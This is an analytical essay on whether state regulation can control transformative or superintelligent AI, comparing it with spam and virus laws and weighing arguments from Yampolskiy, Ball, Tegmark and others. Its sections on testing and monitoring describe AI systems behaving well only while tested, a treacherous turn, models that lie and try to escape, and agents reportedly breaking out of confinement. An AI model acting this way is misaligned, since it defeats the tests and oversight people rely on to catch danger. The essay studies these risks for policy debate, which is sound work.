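# Can government regulation control transformative AI? The arguments and the record of spam, computer-virus and other technology laws

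## What regulation is, and what it would mean for it to control AI

A government regulates a technology when it sets rules for the people who make or use it, checks whether they comply, and acts against those who don't. Some scholars also count markets and social norms as regulation, but the argument over AI is about rules that a state enforces. Researchers and lawyers have disagreed for well over a decade about whether such rules could control artificial intelligence much more capable than today's.

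In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveys the reasons people give for not worrying about AI. One is the belief that governments will step in and prevent any trouble. He replies that laws against hacking, computer viruses and even spam have worked so poorly that it seems unreasonable to rely on legislation to prevent AI risk.

Yampolskiy gave the point a single sentence and cited no measurements of what those laws did. He was answering people who treat future regulation as a reason to skip safety work, and he denies only that the record of technology law gives them grounds for relaxing. His conclusions raise the possibility of two kinds of regulation, a temporary moratorium on research toward human-level AI and an "FDA for algorithms", named after the US agency that approves drugs before their sale. Testing his claim requires knowing which AI he means,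 which kinds of law, and what a law would have to achieve to count as control.

### The AI in question and the companies that build it

Transformative AI is AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and gave more concrete tests. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then causes a change of that size. It would also qualify if, at roughly the cost of a human worker, it could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would qualify too if they became the main driver of such a change.

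This is a high bar, and most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, according to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019). Electricity and the internal combustion engine probably fall short. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that they changed many parts of life but did not remake civilisation as farming did, or raise measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did.

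Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. The AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* explains that "transformative" describes a system's effects on the world, while "superintelligent" describes its abilities, so the two ideas overlap but a system can be one without being the other. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, which might speed up science enormously but be poor at much else. The difference matters for law because a merely transformative system could do its harm in many separate incidents, some of them of familiar kinds such as fraud or intrusive surveillance, and a government could learn from the early ones. The fear about superintelligence is of a single loss of control that nobody can undo.

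A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Legislators need a measurable definition, so California used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in for capability. The state's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and the online archive AGORA reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer, and a developer counts as large if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, so the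 legislature evidently expected the threshold to become outdated.

### The instruments a government has

The most basic difference between kinds of rule is when they apply. An advance rule is one that people must meet before they may act. For example, a driver must pass a test, and a drug maker must show a regulator its trial results. An after-the-fact rule punishes or charges people for something they have already done. Criminal laws against hacking work this way. Nobody needs a licence to own a computer, and the police respond, if at all, after a break-in.

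Liability also works after the fact, but victims start the process by suing. A court then makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. The prospect of paying is supposed to make people careful beforehand.

Disclosure duties require people to publish or report what they are doing, without restricting the activity itself. California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the approach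 "very light-touch".

Governments can also limit inputs. A state that cannot watch everyone who might engage in an activity may still be able to control something they all need. This works best where there is a chokepoint, a scarce input or service that the activity requires and few parties supply. Writers disagreed early on about whether AI would have one. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* cites McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that people could do AI research in a garage, whereas nuclear weapons need substantial infrastructure. It also cites Scherer, who thought in 2015 that AI might be open to regulation because large corporations and government bodies were becoming more prominent in the field.

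Finally, a ban forbids an act outright, either temporarily or permanently. It depends on other instruments, because it has no force until somebody inspects for violations, cuts off supplies or punishes offenders.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with safety rules and found that a government's choice between them should depend on four things: whether the authorities or the people running the activity know more about the danger, whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

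The factors on this list conflict for frontier AI. Developers know their own models far better than any agency does, which favours liability, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the better-informed party. But developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, which favours regulation. Under SB 53, the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A company that only just counted as large under the same law would owe about two years' revenue for the smallest such property loss. Damages beyond what would bankrupt a company cost it nothing more, so the threat of them does not make it more careful. Shavell concluded that society ought to directly constrain activities that carry significant hazards to health or the environment. He was writing about ordinary industrial and consumer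 risks, but his reasoning applies more strongly the further the possible harm exceeds anyone's ability to pay for it.

### Four standards of control

Yampolskiy's charge is that the laws against spam and viruses performed poorly. Poorly by what measure? There are at least four levels of success or failure that people might have in mind when they say a law does or doesn't control something:

- The law changes only paperwork. Companies file documents, officials hold hearings, and the harm goes on as before. Critics call this regulatory theatre.
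- The law lowers the amount of harm. There is less of it than there would have been otherwise, though there may still be a great deal.
- The law keeps harm at a level society can live with. Shops still lose stock to thieves, and they stay open.
- The law prevents even one event.

The same law can be judged a success or a failure depending on whether the standard is preventing a harm or keeping it tolerable. Anti-spam law has failed to prevent spam, since spammers still send it. But spam has been kept tolerable enough that people still use email, though the law may or may not be the reason.

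For superintelligence, Yampolskiy insists on preventing every failure. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) explains why by comparing it with cybersecurity, which aims to reduce the number of successful attacks. When a cyber defence fails, somebody loses money or privacy, or occasionally a life, and the defenders can try again. With a superintelligent system there might be no second try, because everyone could lose everything in a single failure.

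They also hold that every security system eventually fails. If so, nothing meets the standard of zero, including engineering, so it is true but not very informative to say that regulation fails it. The remaining question is how much regulation would reduce the risk. A law that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 5, to use invented figures, would fail the standard of zero but might still be one of the most valuable laws in history.

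In the economics of law enforcement, Becker (1974) asked in *Crime and Punishment* how many offences a society should permit, which he admitted was a strange way to put it. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, assumed that the goal is the degree of compliance society believes it can afford. With enough officers, the police could identify almost every speeding car, but no government hires that many. Stigler allowed that spending might approach such levels for crimes of enormous importance. Societies have therefore normally designed enforcement to keep harm tolerable, and spam law may have performed poorly partly because no one was willing to spend much to stop spam.

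### When breaking the law pays

Deterrence is the effect of expected punishment on people who would otherwise offend. Becker's premise was that a person commits an offence if it promises more than he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. In its simplest form, which leaves out attitudes to risk and the value of the alternatives, the condition is that an offence pays when

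gain > chance of punishment × size of punishment.

Stigler's own example of an expected punishment is a fine of $1,000 with a one in ten chance of conviction, which comes to $100. In an invented example that also includes the gain, an offence brings in $100,000 and carries a 1 percent chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the offence is profitable despite the large fine, with a gain ten times the expected penalty. To make the expected penalty exceed the gain, the state must raise the chance of punishment above 10 percent, raise the penalty above $10 million, or combine smaller increases in both.

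Raising the penalty takes no extra police, but it reaches a limit fairly quickly. Friedman (1981) quotes a rule from the legal scholar Richard Posner that the best penalty equals the social cost of the act divided by the chance of imposing the penalty. For a harm of $1 million and a 1 percent chance, that comes to $100 million, which few offenders have. Stigler adds that very heavy penalties for small offences remove the reason to stop at small ones. If a thief will lose a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the chance of punishment affects the number of offences more than changing its severity, though he found no prominent theory that explained this.

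The police have a somewhat better chance when an offender repeats the crime. Stigler's formula gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of conviction for one offence. If p is 1 percent, the chance after a hundred offences is about 63 percent, but by then the offender in the invented example has taken in $10 million. Stigler also noted that a rising risk of capture gives criminals a strong reason to make rare attempts at very large sums.

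The terms of this inequality are different for a frontier developer than for a spammer. The developer has a headquarters and bank accounts in its own name, so the state can find it, and the chance of punishment for a violation that comes to light could be high. Its possible gain is also far larger, and a fine that would ruin a spammer may be a minor expense. The inequality doesn't cover a developer who sincerely believes a dangerous model is safe, because that developer expects no punishment for the harm the model will do, however large the legal penalty. The threat of later punishment also can't work against an event that would leave no court to impose it, so people who fear such events have a reason to want advance rules or limits on inputs.

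### How to measure what a law did

The effect of a law is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a country passes an anti-spam law and the volume of spam rises by 20 percent over the next two years. If it would have risen by 50 percent without the law, the law left the country with a fifth less spam than it would otherwise have had, even though the volume grew. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the law, so they have to estimate it, usually from the earlier trend or from similar places that passed no such law.

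The same mistake is possible with laws that seem to succeed. The California legislature stated in SB 53 that the major AI developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and that its aim was to make reporting consistent and sufficient across all developers. Anyone who credited the law with every framework available after it took effect would be including documents that already existed.

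Offenders may also respond to a law by moving to a place, time or method that it does not reach, which is called displacement. Stigler compared the professional criminal to a salesman who moves from area to area in search of the best income. If half the fall in offences in one country reappears as a rise in a neighbouring country, the law prevented only half as many offences as the national statistics suggest. Moves between methods are harder to detect, because existing statistics may not count the new method.

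Compliance with a rule is also different from the outcome the rule is meant to achieve. Stigler's example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal year 1966 had the job of keeping labels on furs and textiles truthful. The commission reported that it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. These figures measure activity, but they don't show how many false labels shoppers still met, or how many they would have met with no inspectors. Stigler thought agencies tended to publish such numbers because an annual report is in effect a request for a bigger budget. A harm can also continue when every company obeys the rule, because the rule was aimed at the wrong thing.

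All of this is manageable for spam, where there are billions of events to count, but much harder for a law meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never occurred. A decade without one could mean that the law worked, that the danger was never there, or that everyone was lucky. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were as high as 26 percent, and each year independent of the last, ten years without one would still happen about one time in twenty. Anyone who wants to judge such a law sooner has to study smaller, more frequent failures and reason from those to the large one.

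## The case that regulation cannot control superhuman AI

Yampolskiy's sentence about spam and virus laws is only a small part of his case. He gave much of the rest in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Roman Yampolskiy*, when Fridman asked him whether government regulation was "security theater". His answer took less than a minute, but his papers fill in the reasoning. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

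1. A law has to say what it forbids, and terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human can) have no settled definition.
2. Nobody can meaningfully monitor a training run while it is going on.
3. Tests can show that a system is dangerous, but they can't show that it is safe.
4. Laws stop at borders, so developers can work where the law doesn't apply.
5. The cost of training falls until regulators can't reach everyone who can afford it.
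6. No punishment deters an act that would leave nobody to do the punishing.
7. Penalties designed for humans, such as fines and prison, don't work on an AI.
8. A single failure could be final, so control has to be perfect and has to last forever.

Therefore regulation cannot control superintelligence.

The two premises about punishment extend remarks he made in passing. He told Fridman that people who did something terrible at least used to end up in the history books, but this time there might be no history. In a podcast interview recorded in September 2026, The Great Simplification (2026), he said that people can control one another because they are all about equally powerful, and that this would no longer be true with something a million times smarter.

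The argument depends mainly on the premise that control must be perfect. Without it, the other premises show only that regulation would sometimes fail, and a law that sometimes fails can still prevent a great deal of harm. Yampolskiy (2020) defends the premise in *On Controllability of AI* by analysing only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake.

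He applies the same standard to engineers. He told Fridman that he had once proposed mathematical proofs of safety, then realised that they might reach 99.9 percent but never 100. A system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years makes about 3 × 10^18 of them. Even an error rate of one in a billion billion would produce about three errors, so the only way to meet his standard is never to build the system.

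### Definitions, monitoring and tests

The vagueness of terms such as "AGI" is a problem for regulation. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that AGI used to mean a system that could perform in any domain a human could, and that people had started using the word for superintelligence. He also thought that the models of 2024 were already smarter than the average person when averaged over common human tasks, and that AGI had arrived by that definition. Depending on the definition, a law against "AGI" might therefore outlaw products already on sale or nothing that yet existed.

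But legislators can regulate something easier to measure, as California did with training compute. Speed limits work in a similar way, since a speed above 70 miles an hour is easier to measure than "dangerous driving". Such laws are imprecise, but that doesn't make them unenforceable. A speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, and a compute threshold will miss a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

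The premise about monitoring combines two claims, that the authorities can't know a large training run is happening and that nobody who watches a run can tell what the model will be able to do. Yampolskiy (2024) supports the second claim, arguing in *On monitorability of AI* that accurate monitoring of advanced AI to predict certain capabilities before they appear is infeasible. The paper also cites work by Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who concluded that an observer can't always tell, by inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, whether the robot will always obey the law.

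The result rules out a method that always works, for every robot in every situation, but not methods that work for many of them. Similarly, companies audit their accounting systems even though no general procedure can establish how every possible program will behave.

Monitoring does get harder as systems get more capable. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of ways to manage risks from general-purpose AI, recommends monitoring for abilities that appear in larger models but not in similarly trained smaller ones. It also suggests using AI models to help supervise other models, but acknowledges that the quality of supervision might not keep pace once models perform near or above human level in some domains. So this premise is fairly weak for today's models and much stronger for superintelligence. Even then, a government that only wanted to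 stop large training runs would have to find them but wouldn't have to predict what they would produce.

Yampolskiy is right that testing can show that a system lies but provides rather little evidence that it doesn't. He gave Fridman at least three reasons. First, testers look only for what they think of, just as you wouldn't discover that someone can multiply 20-digit numbers in his head unless you asked. Second, a system might behave well because it knows it is being tested. Third, it might change its behaviour later, when it has learned more or gained more power, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. The first problem affects all complex software, but only a fairly capable system could deliberately behave well during a test.

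Regulators approve drugs even though trials can't rule out every rare side effect either. Yampolskiy himself pointed to cars and drugs as industries where the manufacturer has to show that the product is safe, and complained that AI developers don't have to. If a law put that burden on AI developers, and Yampolskiy is right that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, no developer would ever get a licence. His impossibility results would therefore turn this kind of advance rule into a ban rather than defeat it. He seemed to accept this in 2024, when he said that a pause should last until developers had the means of control, and that it would become permanent if control turned out to be impossible.

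He has a better objection to rules that apply only at release. He asked Fridman to imagine a nine-month training run in which the model becomes superintelligent after two months. Nobody tests it until the run ends, so a dangerous system has existed for seven months by then. On The Great Simplification, he added that companies used to test a system before deciding whether to deploy it, but now a system may be dangerous, or already gone, by the time of the test. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and he thought this confirmed his 2012 prediction that AI would escape any confinement. One escape shows only that some confinement fails, but that is enough to show that a law should apply before training ends.

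In the same interview he complained that companies find in their own tests that models lie, cheat and try to escape, and release them anyway. Even if this were true of every model, it would be an odd argument against regulation, because the tests detected the problems. The companies had no obligation to act on the results, and a legislature can impose one.

### Borders and falling costs

Yampolskiy told Fridman that a pause is always limited by geography because there are other jurisdictions. He made a similar point in 2026, when the host of The Great Simplification asked whether American opposition to data centres might lead to restrictions. He replied that it might limit what the United States can do, but plenty of other places would be happy to have the jobs, so it is "certainly not a stop".

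Earlier in that conversation, though, Yampolskiy corrected the host's claim that developers were training powerful new models all around the world. He said this was happening only in the United States and China, and that luckily other countries weren't capable of it yet. If so, those two governments could together regulate every frontier developer. Getting them to agree may be extremely difficult, but that is a different problem from policing two hundred countries.

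Yampolskiy thinks the Chinese and American governments both have a motive to prevent superintelligence, because neither the Chinese Communist Party nor an American president would remain in charge after someone built a system more capable than all humans combined. This argument should persuade a government that also believes nobody can control such a system. But a government that expects to control it will see it as a prize, and will have a reason to cheat on any agreement.

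He also explained that companies don't stop on their own because a company that stops alone gets replaced by its competitors, so everyone has to stop at the same time. He told Fridman that this was a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly although all would be better off cooperating. Voluntary restraint therefore won't work. But such dilemmas are also a standard reason for having laws, because a rule that binds every company lets each of them stop without losing to the others.

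The premise about cost is conditional. In 2024 Yampolskiy compared the scale of AI projects to the Manhattan Project, and said that regulation would not help if a desktop computer could do the same work five years later, when "any kid in the garage can train a model". He also told Fridman that AGI would cost $1 trillion then, $1 billion the next year and $1 million in a few years, but did not say where the numbers came from. More than two years later he still thought that only two countries could build the most advanced systems, which means that individuals could not yet compete.

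If training costs fall that far, governments will no longer be able to control AI by limiting who can afford to train it. But a new capability is usually expensive at first, so the first superintelligence would probably come from a large company that regulators could identify, and they would have their best chance of control there. Falling costs are a much bigger problem for a permanent ban.

### One violator among many

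The worry about borders and costs rests on the idea that one violator is enough to make regulation fail. One definition of the control problem that Yampolskiy collects covers all advanced AI everywhere, because a single escaped system could pose the threat.

It's easy to put this in numbers. Suppose each of N developers obeys a ban in a given year with probability q, and that each one's behaviour is independent of the others' and of its own behaviour in other years. The chance that all of them obey for a year is q^N, so the chance of at least one breach is

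1 − q^N.

Over t years it is 1 − q^(Nt). With invented values for q, the results are:

| Chance that a developer obeys in a year | 5 developers, 1 year | 5 developers, 10 years | 1,000 developers, 1 year | 1,000 developers, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.9% | 39.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each developer has a 99 percent chance of obeying the ban in any given year, which most tax authorities would consider good compliance, the chance of a breach within a decade is about 40 percent with only five developers. With a thousand developers, a breach in the first year is nearly certain. To keep the ten-year risk below 1 percent, each developer could break the ban at most about once in 5,000 years if there were five developers, or about once in a million years if there were a thousand.

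With five developers, the assumption that breaches are independent makes little difference to the risk in any single year. If all five always broke the ban together, perhaps because the same lax inspector covered them, the yearly chance of a breach would be 1 percent. If their breaches never coincided, it would be 5 percent, barely above the 4.9 percent calculated by assuming independence. With a thousand developers, the chance could be anywhere from 1 percent to certainty, so the alarming estimate for a large group depends heavily on the assumption.

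The figure of 39.5 percent also assumes that a company's compliance in one year is independent of its compliance in other years. If a company that obeys in the first year always will, the chance of a breach among five developers is still 4.9 percent after ten years. But competition could raise the risk by lowering q. Yampolskiy told Fridman that a company only 1 percent better than its rivals captures more of the profits, which makes the risk worth taking. If that pressure cut yearly compliance from 99 to 90 percent, the chance of a breach among five developers in a single year would rise from 4.9 to 41 percent.

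A breach also wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. A company might train a forbidden model that is too weak to do much harm, or the authorities might stop the training run halfway. If one breach in ten led to disaster, the ten-year risk with five developers and 99 percent compliance would fall from 39.5 percent to about 4.9 percent. The calculation also assumes that developers who obey the law are safe. That assumption fits a ban on building superintelligence, but not a law that allows it after a safety check, because Yampolskiy thinks that developers who passed the check would lose control of it too.

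The formula leaves out what would happen without the law. If each of the five developers would then have an even chance of building the forbidden system in any year, the chance that at least one does so in the first year is 97 percent. With the ban and 99 percent compliance, that chance is 4.9 percent. This law fails Yampolskiy's standard, but it delays the forbidden system by about two decades on average.

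### Punishment that comes too late

In Becker's inequality, the expected penalty for an act that kills everyone is zero, however severe the punishment set by law, because the chance of receiving it is zero.

Someone certain that a training run would kill him already has a stronger reason to stop than any prison sentence could give him. But a developer who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 95 percent chance of becoming extremely rich might accept that gamble with his own life. He would also be gambling with about eight billion other lives, and liability can't make him count those losses because nobody would be left to collect damages.

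This objection is strong against rules that punish a catastrophe after it happens, but much weaker against a rule that punishes the training run. A legislature can make an unlicensed training run an offence even if nothing goes wrong, just as drunk driving is an offence even if the driver gets home safely. The developer knows whether it is running one, and the courts are still working because no catastrophe has happened, so the threat of punishment can deter it in the usual way. The authorities may also be able to stop a run by cutting off its power, even if the developer isn't deterred by punishment.

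The threat of disaster won't deter people who want one. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy argued that apparently nothing could be done about someone who designs a dangerous AI on purpose, and he told Fridman that psychopaths and doomsday cults have tried to kill as many people as they could. The threat of disaster also fails to deter terrorists who want a nuclear weapon, but governments respond by keeping the material away from them. Whether governments can do the same with dangerous AI depends on what it takes to build it.

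Human penalties don't work on an AI, but this matters less than it seems to, because regulation would apply to the people who build and run the AI. Yampolskiy likes to compare AI to a pit bull, which, unlike a gun, can decide to hurt you. The law deals with pit bulls by fining their owners or forbidding people to own them. Penalties for the people who build and run an AI would be useful only while they can control it, which is another reason to regulate early.

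### Red tape and the permanent ban

Yampolskiy called much AI regulation theatre, but then told Fridman that he strongly supports all of it. He said that any red tape slows development and will "take money away from compute towards lawyers".

These two positions are hard to reconcile if regulatory theatre means rules that don't change the outcome, because delaying superintelligence by a year would be an important change. Yampolskiy presumably means that the rules don't make AI as safe as advertised, in which case they could still be useful as an obstacle. How well they would slow development is uncertain, since a company with a bigger legal bill might buy fewer chips, or it might keep the chips and hire fewer safety researchers. He gave no estimate of how much delay red tape causes.

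The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Yampolskiy doesn't expect safety research to use it well, since he thinks ten times the money doesn't buy ten times the safety, so any benefit would have to come from politics. He told Fridman that accidents work like vaccines. If an AI killed twelve people, everyone would notice that smoking kills more, and research would continue. On The Great Simplification, however, he saw some promising signs. He said that at least two labs had paused their most advanced research for a couple of weeks, and that perhaps 1,200 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking the government to make a slowdown possible. If alarming incidents can produce such reactions, delay is worth more than his vaccine comparison implies.

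By then he had also moved from demanding a pause to demanding a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with narrow tools such as protein-folding models still allowed. "Not doing things is very easy", he said. That is true of one company, but his own prisoner's dilemma argument explains why it isn't easy for all of them at once.

Yampolskiy's own remedy, a permanent ban, is also a regulation, and it fails by the standard of perfection. A ban removes the need to test whether a superintelligence is safe, but regulators would still have to define what is banned and enforce the ban across borders indefinitely, even as building a superintelligence gets cheaper. In the formula above, any fixed compliance rate below 100 percent makes a breach practically certain over a long enough period.

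The ban can do better only if enforcement keeps improving. If the chance of a breach were 5 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, the chance of a breach ever happening would stay below 10 percent. Falling training costs would tend to raise the yearly chance.

Spam and virus laws can test only part of this case. Lawmakers there also faced vague definitions, foreign offenders and cheap tools, so the history of those laws shows how much such problems matter in practice. It doesn't show how well a law works when a single failure would end the world, because no spam or virus has caused harm on that scale.

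## The case that AI regulation would do more harm than good

Yampolskiy expects regulation to fail, but he would accept almost any regulation because red tape slows development. Other sceptics think regulation could do harm. They worry more about government than about the technology, though some expect the technology to become extremely powerful.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, helped write America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, but he thought most proposals for governing it were premature. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* has since described him as head of strategic futures at OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover.

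### Waiting for the harm

Ball told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to problems once people notice them. He thinks that imposing a guess about the future on millions of people by law takes much more confidence than betting on it as a private investor. In his view, nobody yet knows enough about the economics of AI, for example whether its developers will end up like utilities or like Standard Oil.

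His main worry is path dependency, in which an early choice becomes hard to reverse. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark from late 2025, he used the FDA as his example. The agency's rules assume that a disease is much the same in everyone who has it, so a company tests a drug on a large population and reports the average result. But cancer differs from patient to patient, and treatments may have to differ too. A whole industry now runs those trials and has reasons to keep them.

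Ball would let developers release their models, let courts deal with the harms through liability, and wait to write standards until people had experience to base them on. He expected this to take a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether the standards might arrive after superintelligence, Ball answered "maybe, yes".

Tegmark replied that learning from mistakes worked for cars, which got seat belts and speed limits after many people had died, but that nobody proposes to sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and regulate them after the first accident. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026) adds the objection that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, also admits that good policies were hard to design before the effects of AI had appeared, which is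 roughly Ball's point.

Ball accepts part of the criticism. He conceded to Tegmark that no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic created with its model, and he favours acting early on biosecurity, cybersecurity, transparency and protection for whistleblowers.

Ball's own record shows that reacting can work when the warning comes early enough for a government to pass a law. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at models that might cause more than $500 million in damage. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and scores in biology and cybersecurity jumped. Ball decided that the risk now justified targeted rules, and he supported SB 53 the following year. The warning in this case was a set of test results, and it came before any disaster.

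Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, is puzzled that writers who want targeted rules on catastrophic AI risk so often oppose the actual bills. Ball is a poor example of this because he supports SB 53. A harder question for him is what government should respond to. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Ball told Tegmark that the American founders distrusted raw democratic impulse and deliberately made laws hard to pass. That view is respectable, but it conflicts somewhat with the idea that government exists to respond to the public.

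### Proof of safety before sale

Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In the debate he mostly defended rules that companies must meet in advance, as they already do for drugs and aircraft, with independent experts judging the evidence. He said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may build a reactor. He wanted the same approach for AI, with light requirements for a translation program and heavy ones for the most capable systems.

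Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. An FDA reviewer held up the application, so the drug never went on general sale in the United States, and nearly all of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born elsewhere. The real history supports his case better than his version does, because a rule requiring review before sale kept the drug off the American market.

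Tegmark used the example to answer the objection that nobody can define superintelligence in a statute. A law doesn't have to mention missing limbs to stop a drug that causes them, because it can require the company to test for side effects and show that the benefits outweigh them. He would similarly have the law list outcomes that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons, and require the developer to show that its model won't produce them.

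Ball, like Yampolskiy, doubted that anyone could prove a model safe. He said aviation regulators check a plane's parts against technical standards rather than proving the plane safe, and general-purpose AI has no comparable standards yet. He also expected people with any other grievance about AI, such as those whose jobs or businesses a new model threatened, to use the licensing process as a "cudgel" against the model.

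He said that if the Supreme Court had to vote on each new model, solely on whether it was likely to take over the world, he would be unconcerned, although he wouldn't support the law. But he said a panel of union representatives and other interested parties, voting on whether the model might eliminate jobs, could block something very useful. Tegmark agreed that such things get political, and said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a quantitative case that the model won't overthrow the US government.

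Tegmark and Ball are fairly close on the narrowest possible rule, but disagree about whether it would stay narrow. They disagree much more about the danger. Tegmark put the probability of a catastrophe at over 90 percent if there was no regulation, while Ball put it at about 0.01 percent, a number he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark relied partly on his group's calculation that one popular method of controlling a superintelligence would fail 92 percent of the time even in the most optimistic scenario, but the failure rate of one method isn't the probability of a catastrophe. Even Ball's figure, if the catastrophe is human extinction, comes to about 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify a considerable administrative burden.

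### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such probabilities because there is no set of similar past events to base them on. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicts that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. The essay also cites a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. If change is that slow, institutions have time to adapt and drastic rules are unnecessary.

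*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that misuse is different, because an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

They favor countering misuse through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can get powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction delays the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most unless the state enforces it ever more intrusively. The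 restriction can also fail all at once if someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one.

Cybersecurity is their best example. For years, free programs have found software flaws at a scale no human can match. Governments didn't restrict these programs, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. Still, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and the two admit that government action might have reduced the damage.

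But resilience also needs rules and a competent state. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for biosecurity include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and compulsory screening would put the burden on DNA companies instead of AI companies. They also want the government to fund defences for schools, hospitals and power grids and to coordinate many agencies, but they admit that the federal government isn't known for being good at this. Anyone who doubts that it can license five companies has at least as much reason to doubt that it can protect thousands of hospitals.

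They also concede that some of their recommendations, such as encouraging open releases, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. They don't oppose regulation in general, and they call the choice between regulation and the spread of AI a false one. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

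The legal scholar John McGinnis also argued, in 2010, that government should fund safety research instead of regulating AI, because he thought regulation would fail globally. Unlike a ban, funding works without foreign governments' cooperation, but it doesn't oblige developers to use the results.

### How a safety law could add to the danger

The post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses short fictional scenes to argue that regulation is likely to make AI more dangerous, not just more costly to develop. In the first scene, a safety researcher named Alice worries that a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. The regulator, however, won't approve the model until she fixes its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos. The rules were written before the invention that worries her. Her manager tells her to work only on getting approval or lose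 her job.

This could happen, since a company has only so many safety researchers. Tegmark expects the opposite effect. He guessed that leading AI companies spend about 1 percent of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials, and argued that researchers gain money and respect when a product can't go on sale without their work. If he is right, Alice's team would grow, and some of the new people could look into the abilities that worry her. But that depends on what the regulator requires, and a detailed checklist would put more researchers in Alice's position than a general duty to find and report the worst risks.

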